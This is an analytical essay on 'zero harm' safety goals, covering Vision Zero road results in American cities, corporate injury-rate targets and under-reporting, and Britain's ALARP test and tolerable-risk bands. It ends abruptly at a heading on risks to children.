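Traffic deaths in New York City fell 31%, from 299 in 2013 to 205 in 2025, the lowest since records began in 1910, according to NYC DOT's *Traffic Deaths Reach All-time Low* (2026). In 2024, the year by which the city had promised zero deaths, there were 253, only 15% fewer than in 2013. About half of the improvement came in 2025, the year the city began charging drivers to enter central Manhattan. *NYC records its lowest number of traffic deaths ever in 2025* (Quigley, 2026) reports that campaigners credit both the charge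 and street redesigns. The first half of 2026 was only the fifth safest on record, though pedestrian deaths were more than 42% below their level when Vision Zero launched, according to NYC DOT's *Mamdani Administration Announces Pedestrian Deaths at Historic Low* (2026).

New York has more than twice as many residents as Los Angeles but had 85 fewer traffic deaths in 2025. Much of that gap existed before Vision Zero because New Yorkers drive far less.

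### Nine years without a death in Hoboken

Hoboken's last traffic death was on 17 January 2017, according to New Jersey 101.5. Ravi Bhalla, who ran the city's Vision Zero programme as mayor, called the record "all the proof you need that Vision Zero works" in InsiderNJ's *Assemblyman Ravi Bhalla Celebrates Hoboken’s Nine Years With Zero Traffic Deaths*. Reasons to be Cheerful's *The city where traffic fatalities vanished* makes the case by comparing Hoboken with a typical American city of 60,000 people, which would have six to eight traffic deaths a year.

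That comparison is misleading because the typical American city has fast, wide roads, while Hoboken is a dense square mile of old streets. The table shows the probability of nine years without a death at different underlying death rates, if deaths occur independently.

| Assumed deaths per year | Expected deaths in nine years | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (a typical American city of this size) | 63 | practically nil |
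| 1.7 (New York's 2021 death rate) | 16 | 1 in 6 million |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 1 in 90 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 1 in 9 |

Hoboken's record shows that it is very safe, and much safer per resident than New York. The record can't show that the programme caused this, because Hoboken may have been nearly as safe before. Bloomberg's *The New Jersey mayor with a plan to end traffic deaths* describes Hoboken's traffic problem as less serious than New York's to begin with. If the city previously averaged one death every four years, it had about a one-in-six chance of having none in the seven years from 2019 to 2025 even if nothing changed. Reporters visit the towns with no deaths, but about ten in a hundred towns with that level of risk would go nine years without one by luck.

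The timing also raises doubts about how much the programme contributed. Streetsblog San Francisco's *How Hoboken Has Eliminated Traffic Deaths* (2021) dates it to about 2019, two years after the run without deaths began. The big physical changes came later. The city expanded its bike lanes by 38% in 2019 and 2020, cut the speed limit to 20 mph in 2022 and has built more than 40 kerb extensions, which shorten crossings and make drivers turn more slowly. Ryan Sharp, the city's transport director, concedes in Streetsblog San Francisco's *A New Jersey City Eliminated Traffic Deaths for 4 Years* (2022) that other cities would need a far more extensive and expensive overhaul.

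Injuries are a better test than deaths in a city this small because they are more common. The City of Hoboken (2024) reported 18% fewer injury crashes and 62% fewer serious injuries in 2023 than in 2022. But one year is a short period, and serious injuries can also be rare enough to vary widely from year to year. For example, a drop from 13 to 5 would be a 62% fall.

### Comparisons with other places

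A city's trend in traffic deaths is not enough to separate the effect of Vision Zero from the effects of safer cars, the pandemic or the economy. KPMG compared death rates across cities, but all of them had adopted Vision Zero, so the comparison is little help in measuring the effect of adoption. Results varied even among the three American cities that KPMG counted as the most successful. From 2015 to 2021, traffic deaths per 100,000 residents fell from 4.52 to 3.58 in San Francisco and barely changed in New York, going from 2.86 to 2.88. In Boston they rose from 3.74 in 2017 to 4.76 in 2021.

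A stronger design compares a city with its neighbours before and after the policy. *Major Traffic Safety Reform and Road Traffic Injuries Among Low-Income New York Residents* (Kacie Dragan and Sherry Glied, 2024) does this for New York City and the surrounding counties from 2009 to 2021, using claims from Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. After Vision Zero began, the city had roughly 78 fewer injuries per 100,000 people a year than expected from its earlier trend and the neighbouring counties. The gain reversed during the pandemic. This is the best evidence that an American programme prevented injuries, but it measures the combined effect of New York's cameras, lower speed limits and redesigned streets, and can't isolate what the promise of zero added.

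The Los Angeles City Administrative Officer reported that crashes that killed or seriously injured people fell by 26% to 61% on three streets after they were rebuilt, though two of the three figures cover pedestrians only. Three kinds of signal were followed by falls of 57% to 100% in crashes that injured pedestrians. These numbers probably exaggerate the benefit, because the city picked sites with bad records, and a place that has just had an unusually bad few years tends to improve even if nobody rebuilds it. A fair test would need similar streets that the city left alone.

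### Children and streets near schools

The best result for children comes from New York, before the city adopted Vision Zero. Charles DiMaggio and Guohua Li (2013) studied the city's Safe Routes to School programme, which improved crossings, signals and road layouts near schools with high injury rates. The injury rate for school-age pedestrians at school travel times fell by 44% in neighbourhoods with these improvements and hardly changed in those without them. Because New York had no citywide zero target at the time, the result suggests that children benefit from the engineering whatever the goal.

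Los Angeles made children a priority in its 2017 target. It promised 11 school safety zones by 2017, with a limit of 15 mph within 500 feet of a school, and finished them in 2019. The next 50 were due in 2020 and were finished in August 2023. The state ranks large cities with first place as the worst. Between 2017 and 2020, Los Angeles went from fifth to second for casualties among pedestrians under 15, while its overall rank improved from first to fifth. Child casualties are few enough that small changes can shift a city's rank, but KPMG still singled out the under-15s as a trend that needed attention.

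### Who answered for the missed dates

Nobody in Los Angeles appears to have lost a job or a budget over the missed targets. Garcetti left office in 2022, three years before his deadline. The council asked for an audit that year, KPMG dated its report December 2023, and the public saw it in April 2025. The council acted on 5 December 2025, less than four weeks before the deadline year ended. Its main decisions, set out in the Los Angeles City Council's *Transportation Committee Report* (2025), were to move $1.7 million of uncommitted Vision Zero money into an education campaign, a new street design manual and preparation for speed cameras, and to order a new action plan and a series of progress reports. None of the report's 14 recommendations penalised an agency or set a new date for reaching zero.

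The transport department (LADOT) faced cuts in 2025 because of a citywide budget shortfall, not as a penalty. It warned that the proposed layoffs threatened its safety work (LADOT, 2025). Financial pressure could therefore weaken the programme just as the council was asking it to improve.

San Francisco, which had also promised zero traffic deaths by 2024, faced a more formal review. A civil grand jury, a panel of residents that investigates local government, wrote a report called *Failed Vision*. Local law then required a public hearing (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, 2025). Such a hearing makes officials explain themselves but doesn't punish them.

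In March 2024, Los Angeles voters passed a tougher policy, Measure HLA. It requires the city to build the bus, bike and pedestrian improvements already in its street plan whenever it resurfaces a long enough stretch of road, and residents can sue if it doesn't. A judge can establish whether a bike lane exists much more easily than hold one department legally responsible for 290 deaths with many different causes.

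### Did the goal bring money and street changes?

Defenders say the goal brought funding and street changes that cities would not otherwise have had. The evidence on funding is decent. Los Angeles had no dedicated safety programme before 2015, and its spending rose quickly over the next two years. Phoenix told KPMG that it adopted Vision Zero to qualify for federal transport money. Since 2021, the federal Safe Streets and Roads for All programme has explicitly required cities that want construction grants to have a safety plan with a public commitment to reach zero eventually. A city can therefore gain substantial funding by making the commitment, whether or not it fulfils it.

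KPMG found that the $1.5 million a year for Vision Zero police overtime in Los Angeles came out of existing funds. The street changes are easier to credit to Vision Zero. They include the redesign of West Adams Boulevard, which went ahead after a council member had vetoed it. But there is no way to know how many of these changes the transport department would have made anyway.

Streetsblog USA's *Where Cities Are Investing Vision Zero Is Working* (2025) responds to sceptics that the policy succeeds where cities put money into it, but concedes that too many places adopt a plan and don't follow through. This is plausible, but the policy becomes hard to test if supporters attribute every failure to a lack of commitment. The argument also gives up part of the original claim, which was that promising zero would produce the commitment. In Los Angeles, that commitment lasted about two years, and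 by 2018 the steering committee had stopped meeting.

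## Zero-harm programmes in the workplace

Many large employers have also promised zero harm at work, under names such as Zero Harm, Mission Zero and Target Zero. Los Angeles lost little by missing its target, but companies often tie pay and contracts to their injury figures, and the people with money at stake have some control over which injuries get counted.

### How a company programme works

A zero-harm programme usually begins with a public commitment by senior managers, based on the belief that every accident is preventable. Sherratt (2014), in *Exploring 'Zero Target' safety programmes in the UK construction industry*, describes large British contractors advertising their programmes on websites and on the hoardings around building sites. She suggests that the "zero" slogan may inspire some workers and alienate others, who think zero is unattainable in such a dangerous industry. Programmes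 normally also include site rules, safety training, accident investigations and an injury rate that head office uses to compare sites.

A crew may share a prize for a month without a recorded injury, and an executive's annual bonus may include a payment for a low recorded injury rate. Clients may refuse bids from contractors whose rate is above a set limit, such as 1.0. That limit is an acceptable-risk threshold, even if the contractor's slogan is "zero harm".

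The usual American measure is the total recordable incident rate, or TRIR:

TRIR = recordable cases × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

A hundred people working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks work 200,000 hours, so the rate is roughly the number of recordable cases per 100 full-time workers a year. Cases are recordable mainly when they lead to death, time off, restricted duties, loss of consciousness or medical treatment beyond first aid. Many companies also use a lost-time rate, which counts only injuries that keep someone off work.

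Suppose a contractor has 400 employees who each work 2,000 hours a year, and eight of them have recordable injuries. (These figures are invented.) Its rate is:

8 × 200,000 ÷ 800,000 = 2.0

If two of the eight injured workers had cuts that needed stitches, and a site medic had closed them with adhesive strips instead, the rate would have been 1.5, because American rules treat the strips as first aid, which the rate leaves out. The rate would still have been 2.0 if one of the eight had died.

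In April 2010, an explosion on Transocean's Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people. The company later told shareholders that its safety record for that year was exemplary as measured by its total recordable incident rate (TRIR) and a companion measure of severity, and it paid executives bonuses that partly reflected that record. After public criticism, the executives gave the safety portion of their bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

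### How much of the rate is chance

Even when a small company reports its injuries honestly, the yearly count is weak evidence of how safe its workers are. The table shows how much chance alone would move the yearly rate of a company whose underlying rate is exactly 1.0, if injuries occur independently.

| Full-time workers | Hours worked | Expected cases | Range of the rate in 95% of years |
|---|---|---|---|
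| 100 | 200,000 | 1 | 0 to 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 2 million | 10 | 0.4 to 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 20 million | 100 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 150,000 | 300 million | 1,500 | 0.95 to 1.05 |

When a client compares a contractor with an injury rate of 0.8 to one with a rate of 1.1, the difference is mostly due to chance unless both contractors are very large. A company with 100 workers that averages one injury a year has a 37% chance of recording none in a given year, without any improvement in safety. If it pays a bonus for each injury-free year, it will pay out in more than one year in three on average.

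Matthew Hallowell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from company records in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (2020). They attributed 96 to 98% of the variation in companies' rates to chance and found no discernible link between the rate and deaths. They also concluded that a company needs hundreds of millions of hours of work before it can justify reporting its rate to even one decimal place. Few companies have that many hours in a year, and a rate pooled over several years may describe conditions that no longer exist.

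### The dispute over British contractors

The best-known test of zero programmes is by Sherratt and Dainty (2017), in *UK construction safety*. They took the 20 largest contractors by turnover, used the contractors' websites to decide which had a zero programme, and combined this with official accident data from 2011–12 to 2014–15. The fullest account of their figures outside the paper is in *Observations on Zero Harm, and the Management of Health & Safety* (2020), a rebuttal by the accident-investigation firm Neucom.

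| | Nine firms with a zero programme | Eleven firms without one |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 4 | 0 |
| Major or specified injuries | 214 | 135 |
| Deaths and such injuries per £1 billion of turnover | 7 | 6 |

"Major" and "specified" injuries are official categories that include amputations and most broken bones. Sherratt and Dainty concluded that working under a zero policy appeared to slightly increase the risk of a life-changing or fatal accident, and called this a possible "zero paradox". They advised caution about the finding but still thought the large firms dropping zero policies were right to do so.

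Neucom argues that the paper puts at least one company in the wrong group. Three workers died in accidents connected with the contractor Laing O'Rourke between November 2013 and October 2014. Its board had signed up to a programme called Mission Zero, but Neucom found little sign that many sites practised it. If those deaths belong with the firms that had no programme, the totals become one death in the zero group and three in the other. The paper names no companies, so Neucom had to infer that Laing O'Rourke was in the zero group.

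The correction reverses the comparison of deaths but barely affects the combined rate, because the two groups had 353 deaths and serious injuries between them. To reclassify the company properly, Neucom would also have to move its serious injuries and turnover, but gives neither figure. The argument is also logically flawed, because a zero programme can never fail if a company stops counting as a zero company whenever its safety management is poor. Supporters of Vision Zero in American cities have the same problem when they blame each failure on a lack of commitment.

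However, Neucom is right that a website can't show what happens on a building site. It cites a safety director at a major contractor who called his company's zero programme "window dressing for clients". Sherratt and Dainty's results therefore describe companies that advertise a zero target, some of which may do little to meet it.

The small numbers are a more serious weakness. If the published rates are exact, the zero group had about 58% of the turnover. If both groups were equally safe, all four deaths would fall in the zero group about one time in nine. For deaths and serious injuries together, the 95% range for the zero group's risk runs from 6% lower than the other group's to 45% higher. Rounding adds more uncertainty, since true rates of 6.6 and 6.4 would appear as 7 and 6.

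Turnover is a poor substitute for hours worked, because a more expensive building does not always need more labour. Some firms with zero programmes may also do more dangerous work, or have adopted the programmes after a run of accidents. The study therefore doesn't show that zero programmes make sites more dangerous. It is better evidence against a large benefit. If the programmes had cut serious injuries by a third or a half, the zero group would probably have had a visibly lower rate, unless its work was much riskier to begin with.

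After the Laing O'Rourke deaths, the courts dealt with breaches of safety law, not the failure to meet the zero-harm target. In one case, two of the group's companies pleaded guilty and were fined £1.3 million and £1.2 million. An inspector said they could easily have prevented the death by acting on earlier warnings. Yet John Green, the group's head of safety, said the projects where people died had been "performing well on safety". The company later moved away from zero harm towards "safety differently", which involves greater acceptance of accidents as part of working life, according to Construction Management's *Is it time to embrace 'Safety Differently'?*.

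### Injuries that never reach the record

Critics of zero programmes say that they encourage people to hide injuries. For Moore, Cigularov and colleagues (2013), in *Construction Workers' Reasons for Not Reporting Work-Related Injuries*, 135 members of an American union of plumbers and pipefitters answered a postal survey. Of these, 36 (27%) said they had at some time failed to report a work injury. The 36 could choose several reasons from a list:

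| Reason | Workers |
|---|---|
| The injury was small | 26 |
| Pain is a natural part of the job | 17 |
| Fear of not being hired again after a claim | 9 |
| Fear of losing the current job | 8 |
| Wanting the safety reward for no lost time | 5 |
| Not wanting co-workers to lose their rewards | 1 |

The 27% is a share of workers over careers that averaged 21 years, so it doesn't mean that 27% of injuries went unreported. Only 22% of the members who received the survey returned it, and they may not have been typical. The researchers did not ask whether employers had zero programmes. The answers suggest that fear for one's job is a more common reason for silence than cash rewards. Workers could therefore still keep quiet to be hired for the next project, even if their employer abolished every safety bonus.

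Moore and colleagues also describe an earlier study, led by Glenn Pransky, in which 30% of manufacturing workers said an injury had caused them to miss work or restrict their duties, but only 5% had an injury in the official log. The researchers partly blamed the gap on a reward scheme with unrealistic injury targets set by senior management.

National data suggest a second way to lower the count, which is to reclassify injuries, for example from lost time to restricted work. Welch, Dong and colleagues (2007), in *Is the Apparent Decrease in Injury and Illness Rates in Construction*, found that lost-time injury rates at the largest American construction employers fell by as much as 92% between 1988 and 1999. That figure combines two different sets of companies, 14 major contractors up to 1994 and 17 members of a "Zero Accident Project" afterwards. Across the industry, restricted-work cases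 rose from 0.7 to 1.2 per 100 workers between 1990 and 2000.

An employer can avoid recording an injury as lost time by finding a job the injured person can still do. A carpenter with a broken wrist who spends three weeks answering the phone in the site office is recorded as having lost no time. This may be good for the carpenter, who keeps earning, but it makes the site look safer without preventing any injuries.

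Reclassification explains only part of the fall in the construction industry's rate of injuries with days off work. That rate dropped by about 2.7 per 100 workers between 1992 and 2003, while restricted-work cases rose by only 0.5 in the overlapping period that Welch and colleagues report. Unreported injuries could account for more of the fall. On one large project, the official log included only 27% of the recordable injuries that hospital emergency departments had treated. In Michigan, the national survey captured 57% of construction injuries that kept people off work for more than a week.

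Deaths are much harder to hide, and they fell far less. Between 1992 and 2003, the death rate in American construction fell by 16%, while the lost-time rate fell by 51%. Cooper, in *The efficacy of industrial safety science constructs for addressing serious injuries*, describes a similar gap in Britain between 1986 and 2018: minor injuries fell by about 66%, but deaths and serious injuries stayed at around 24,000 a year. These figures are counts, so they aren't adjusted for changes in the size of the workforce. In 2012, employers also stopped having to report injuries that caused four to seven days off, which removed about 29,000 minor injuries from the next year's total.

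Minor and serious injuries often have different causes, so the gap does not prove concealment. In 1931 the American insurance investigator Herbert Heinrich theorised that both kinds share the same causes, and that reducing small accidents would prevent deaths. Safety managers long relied on this theory, but Cooper cites growing evidence against it. Gloves and tidy floors prevent many cuts and sprains but do not protect someone under a falling concrete panel. A company could halve its TRIR without hiding any injuries and leave its workers just as likely to be killed.

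Employers can also lower their injury counts by transferring risky work to independent contractors. American companies generally do not log injuries to contractors who run their own businesses. Welch and colleagues report that between 14 and 24% of construction employers in Massachusetts misclassified some workers as contractors, though companies have tax and insurance reasons to do this whether or not they have a zero target. Zero programmes may worsen under-reporting but did not create it, since small firms also seem to under-report heavily and few of them run elaborate safety programmes.

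### The case for a zero accident vision

The main evidence in favour is *Success factors for the implementation of a Zero Accident Vision (ZAV)* (Zwetsloot, Kines and colleagues, 2015). The researchers studied 27 companies in seven European countries, all of which had committed to the idea that every accident is preventable. They surveyed 8,819 managers and workers, interviewed company representatives and held workshops.

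They could compare answers to 20 of their survey questions with answers from more than 200 other companies and sites. Workers at the 27 companies gave significantly better answers on all 11 questions about management, such as whether managers put safety first under production pressure and whether accident investigators look for causes instead of culprits. Answers to the nine questions about how workers themselves treat safety did not differ consistently. This is evidence against the claim that zero-harm programmes always produce blame and fear, at least in companies that take them seriously.

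The study does not show that the companies had fewer accidents. The researchers acknowledge that it had no control group without a zero commitment, no data over time and no reliable way to connect the companies' practices to accident rates. Nobody knows how many of the comparison companies also had zero programmes. The 27 companies may already have been well managed before they adopted the vision, and companies that tried it and gave up were not in the sample. A German accident-insurance body that was preparing a national prevention campaign helped pay for the research.

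New Zealand Aluminium Smelters adopted the slogan "Our Goal is Zero" in 1990 and was named the safest smelter of its class in the world in 2007, according to Zwetsloot and Kines, who cite a study by Stephen Young. The company automated hazardous jobs and redesigned equipment, and it put much less effort into changing how individual workers behaved. Its approach resembles Sweden's emphasis on road design. But new technology could have made the smelter safer over those 17 years whatever its slogan, so the case shows how a zero goal can work but doesn't establish how much the goal contributed to the improvement.

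Supporters and critics disagree about whether zero is a target at all. Zwetsloot, Leka and Kines (2017), in *Vision Zero*, call it a process of steady improvement. They consider it a misuse to hold people accountable for reaching zero, especially with financial incentives, or to concentrate on incident rates. Sherratt and Dainty, in *Responses to the Vision Zero Articles*, ask why anyone would put a number in the name of something that is not a numerical goal. They add that if managers misunderstand the idea so easily, the idea is at fault. The objection is fair because a safety policy has to work with the managers who will apply it. It is also awkward for supporters that their best case, the smelter, openly treated zero as its goal.

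### The goal and the bonus

The evidence on hidden injuries mostly concerns rewards and job security, while the evidence in favour of zero-harm programmes mostly concerns management. The two sides are therefore often discussing different things, since a company can adopt a zero-harm target or tie pay to injury counts, either without the other.

In an invented example, each member of a 20-person crew will receive $500 if nobody has a recordable injury in three months. On the last day, one of them cuts a hand badly enough to need stitches. Reporting it would cost the crew $10,000, and the injured worker would have to face 19 disappointed colleagues. The crew receives the same bonus whether nobody is injured or an injury goes unreported. A bonus for keeping the injury rate below 2.0 would create the same pressure whenever the crew was one injury short of the limit. With a zero target, the crew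 is in that position from the first day, and once someone reports an injury, the bonus gives the crew no further reason to be careful.

Removing the bonus removes that pressure, but a zero goal may still discourage reporting if managers treat each injury as a personal failure. Companies can reduce this risk by rewarding things people have no reason to hide, such as reporting a broken guardrail or fixing it. Workers can inflate these process measures with trivial reports, but a false hazard report does less damage than a concealed injury. Moore and colleagues cite research in which some reward schemes reduced accidents and increased preventive behaviour, so the effect of a scheme depends on its details.

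None of these studies compares companies that have the same zero goal but different pay schemes, so they can't measure the effects of the goal and the pay scheme separately. The case against tying pay to injury counts is still stronger than the case against the goal, because it creates a clear incentive to conceal injuries, and workers name that incentive as a reason for not reporting them.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American federal workplace-safety agency, has similarly restricted rewards that could discourage injury reporting, but it has not prohibited zero goals. In a 2012 memo to its regional offices, it warned that rewards such as a prize draw open only to uninjured employees, or a team bonus for a period without injuries, could amount to unlawful discrimination against workers who report if the reward was large enough. A 2016 rule explicitly prohibited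 employers from retaliating against workers for reporting injuries, and OSHA said that withholding a reward because of a report could violate the rule.

OSHA softened its position in October 2018, saying that employers may reward low injury rates as long as the scheme does not discourage reporting. An employer that withholds a prize after an injury is unlikely to break the rule if it also takes steps to encourage reporting, such as rewarding employees who identify hazards, training them in their right to report and checking whether they feel free to do so. An inspector therefore has to judge whether the scheme as a whole discourages reporting. The injury log is not enough to determine this, because it would be empty whether nobody was injured or nobody reported an injury.

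## Britain's limits for tolerable risk

British law requires employers to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). It does not require zero harm, even from contractors that advertise zero harm. The national regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has also published figures for the risk of death that it considers intolerable.

### From a coal mine to a national test

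The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case. A miner had died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed, and his widow sued. The Coal Mines Act 1911 gave mine owners an absolute duty to keep the roof and sides of roadways secure. An owner could escape liability only by proving that preventing the breach was not "reasonably practicable", according to a summary of the case by the legal charity CASCAIDr (*Edwards v National Coal Board*, 2017).

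Lord Justice Asquith compared the test to a pair of scales, with the risk on one side and the money, time and trouble needed to avert it on the other. The owner has a defence only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant by comparison. An owner must therefore adopt a safeguard even if its burden somewhat outweighs its benefit.

The burden of proof is on the employer rather than the bereaved family. The employer has to show that a safeguard was plainly not worth its price. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 applies the same test to employers' general duties to workers and the public, and it places the same burden on defendants in criminal trials.

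The numbers came later, from the nuclear industry. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended that the authorities explain what level of risk they thought tolerable. HSE responded in February 1988 with a document that compared nuclear risks with other risks. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (HSE, 2001) extended the approach to every workplace hazard.

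### The three bands

| Band | One person's risk of death per year | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity must stop unless the operator can reduce the risk, with rare exceptions |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The operator must reduce the risk until further cuts would be grossly disproportionate |
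| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | The operator must maintain its controls, and HSE does not usually ask for more |

A "tolerable" risk is one that society will live with, even if not everyone is happy with it, for the sake of benefits such as jobs or electricity, provided that someone is controlling it properly. HSE chose one in a million for the lowest band because it is tiny compared with the background risk of death, which averages about 1 in 100 per year over a lifetime.

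HSE sets a separate limit for disasters. It considers the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if the estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years.

HSE acknowledges that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000 the risk of death was about 1 in 13,000 in agriculture and 1 in 14,600 in mining and quarrying. Even in these industries, the risk was less than a tenth of the limit for workers, which HSE had derived from the activities that are hardest to control.

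Most of the pressure on employers comes from established good practice, which HSE expects them to follow whatever the risk estimate. A machine with dangerous moving parts, for example, needs its guard even if someone uses it for only five minutes a week. A company can't use a cost calculation to avoid good practice unless it shows that its alternative is at least as effective. The calculation matters mainly for large investments where no accepted practice exists.

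### Gross disproportion in numbers

Imagine a warehouse with 400 workers, each of whom has a 1 in 40,000 chance per year of being killed by a forklift truck. That is within the tolerable band, and the expected number of deaths is 0.01 a year. The company already follows good practice. A new sensor system would stop the trucks when a person is near, reduce the expected deaths to 0.002 a year and last for 25 years. It would cost £1.5 million. (The warehouse and its figures are invented.)

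The system would prevent 0.008 × 25 = 0.2 deaths. The official value of preventing one death at work is £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, according to HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*. About three-quarters of that is for the loss of life itself, and the rest covers costs such as lost output. The benefit is therefore:

0.2 × £2,264,000 = £452,800

The system costs 3.3 times as much as its benefit is worth, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under ALARP, the company must multiply the benefit by a "disproportion factor" before comparing it with the cost. The table shows the most the company would have to spend.

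| Value of preventing a death | Multiplier of 2 | Multiplier of 5 | Multiplier of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the official value | £0.45 million | £1.13 million | £2.26 million |
| Official value | £0.91 million | £2.26 million | £4.53 million |
| Twice the official value | £1.81 million | £4.53 million | £9.06 million |

At the official value of preventing a death, the company can refuse the £1.5 million system if the multiplier is 2 but must install it if the multiplier is 5. If that value were twice as high, the company would have to buy the system at any of the three multipliers. Doubling is plausible, since HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* doubles the value for deaths from cancer. A full calculation would also count the injuries that the system prevents.

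There is no fixed rule for the multiplier. HSE's checklist allows any figure above 1, with higher figures for greater risks, though HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely. The company has to justify the figure it uses, and it can't argue that it is too poor to pay, because HSE wants the same standard for every firm.

The official value reflects what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of a particular person's life. When HSE used a value of £1 million in 2001, it explained that this meant an average person would pay about £10 to reduce the risk of death by 1 in 100,000.

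When an accident is very unlikely, the calculated benefit of preventing it can be surprisingly small, even if it would kill many people. The checklist describes a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and permanently injure 40. Eliminating that risk would be worth £9,283 over the plant's 25-year life. With a multiplier of 10, the company might reasonably have to spend about £93,000.

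### The European challenge

The European Commission thought the British test was too lenient on employers. A 1989 EU directive required employers to ensure workers' safety and health "in every aspect related to the work". It let governments limit employers' responsibility only for events such as unforeseeable accidents beyond their control. HSE reports that the Commission objected to the phrase "reasonably practicable" because the directive contained no such qualification. Agence Europe's *Court accepts “reasonably practicable” qualification in British legislation* (2007) describes the complaint as one about an "escape clause".

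The Commission had a reasonable point. Under the British test, an employer can lawfully leave a known, preventable danger in place because the remedy costs too much. The worker's protection then depends partly on the price of the safeguard, a factor the directive did not mention.

Britain argued that if the duty had no limit, an employer who had taken every sensible precaution could still be guilty of a crime when an accident happened. HSE had argued in 2001 that such unqualified duties can make bad law because nobody can guarantee absolute safety. Under the existing test, employers already had to prove their defence.

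The European Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's case in June 2007. A summary of the judgment, *Commission v United Kingdom (Social Policy)*, reports that the directive set out a general duty but did not specify any form of liability or require employers to be liable when they were not at fault. The Commission had not shown that the British defence breached the directive. The barrister Brent McDonald (2007), in *Being reasonable*, thought the Commission lost because it lacked a clear argument backed by evidence, and that the Advocate General's opinion might still lead to a tougher test.

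The court therefore let Britain keep its test without deciding that cost is the right limit on safety. Even if the Commission had won, quarries and foundries could have stayed open, but their owners would have been responsible for more of the harm that occurred despite reasonable precautions.

### Britain's record

In the year to March 2026, 126 workers died in accidents at work in Great Britain, or 0.37 per 100,000 workers, according to HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026). That is provisionally the lowest annual count on record outside the pandemic years, down from 217 twenty years earlier and 495 in 1981. The rate has fallen more slowly in recent years.

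Two sources compare this record with those of other countries. The *International comparison of workplace fatal injury rate* in Singapore's 2024 workplace-safety report gives simple three-year averages. HSE's *Comparisons of work-related fatal injuries between Great Britain and other countries* (2026) uses a statistical model with data up to 2023 to adjust for each country's workforce size and mix of industries.

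| Country | Deaths per 100,000 workers (simple average) | Modelled death rate (Great Britain = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 0.3 | 0.59 |
| United Kingdom | 0.4 | 1 (Great Britain only) |
| Sweden | 0.7 | 1.10 |
| Australia | 1.4 | 1.78 |
| Japan | 1.5 | 1.64 |
| United States | 3.6 | 4.42 |

The simple averages make Britain look better than it is. They put Sweden's death rate 75% above Britain's, but the model puts it only 10% above, a gap that could be due to chance. One reason is that British work-death figures normally exclude road accidents, which many other countries count, so HSE added them for the model. Some differences remain, such as how long after an accident a death still counts. HSE (2026) warns against using the results to rank countries, because the model compares each one only with Great Britain.

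HSE estimates that past exposure at work causes about 13,000 deaths a year from lung disease and cancer, roughly a hundred times the number killed in accidents. Many of these deaths result from conditions decades ago, so they are a poor guide to how well employers control risks now.

A country can evidently let cost limit employers' duties and still have few fatal accidents. It is much harder to show that the British test is why Britain has few. The modelled British death rate fell by about 2% a year, and HSE could not distinguish the trend in most of the other countries from Britain's.

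### Does a threshold give permission to stop?

A worker's risk of 1 in 5,000 is below the upper limit, but the law still requires the employer to reduce it unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This duty applies even in the lowest band, so an employer who could remove a 1 in 2 million risk with a £20 bracket should fit it.

In practice, HSE doesn't usually press for further action in the lowest band, so a company that calculates a low enough figure has little to fear from stopping there. Four safety consultants, including Stanley and Nicholls, note in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that industry widely uses HSE's 2001 document, and their title suggests they think poorly of how companies use such targets. HSE itself calls its figures guidelines, not "rigid benchmarks".

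Farming shows that the upper limit can have little effect. The risk of death in agriculture, forestry and fishing was about 1 in 12,400 in 2025–26, slightly worse than the 1 in 13,000 in 1999–2000, although the definitions may not match exactly and the yearly number of deaths is small. The risk could have tripled without reaching the limit for workers. In construction, it fell from about 1 in 21,000 to roughly 1 in 50,000 over a similar period. Both industries were under the same legal test, so their different records must have other causes. One is probably that farming has many self-employed and older workers, who generally have higher death rates.

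The objection is therefore strong against a fixed numerical limit and weaker against ALARP as a whole. ALARP requires more safeguards as they become cheaper, and HSE expects companies to review their risks periodically, but somebody has to notice the drop in cost. Sweden's road targets make the demand for progress more visible, because they have dates and the public can see when the government misses them.

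### Who supplies the estimates

The company usually knows most about its own equipment, so it often produces the risk estimate that determines how much it must spend. In the chemical plant example, an estimate of one explosion every 300,000 years instead of every 100,000 would reduce the maximum reasonable spending from £93,000 to £31,000. Nobody could disprove either estimate by watching the plant for 25 years.

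HSE's rules limit this problem. Its inspectors challenge inflated costs, and a company must show that its conclusion would still hold under reasonable changes to its assumptions. Some inputs are uncertain by a factor of three or more. If a company has not used the most cautious figure, and the cost exceeds the limit by less than that factor, HSE does not consider the calculation a convincing reason to reject the safeguard. Operators of some major hazards must also submit a "safety case", a documented argument that their controls are adequate.

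These checks depend on an inspector with enough expertise and time to question the company's model. The company bears the burden of proof, so uncertainty should count against it. That helps less when the inspector has only the company's optimistic estimate and no independent data to test it against.

### Who chooses the risk

An employer saves money by not installing a safeguard, while the worker bears the extra risk. The multiplier partly compensates for this by giving the worker's safety more weight than the employer's money. A worker also receives wages and may be able to find another job, though workers in a town with one large employer have little choice.

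HSE's limit for the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers, because it applies to people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". People who live near a chemical plant, for example, may get no direct benefit from it. HSE consults the public about its rules and accepts that not everyone will agree to take a tolerable risk, but residents who object still have to live with it.

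### When the people at risk are children

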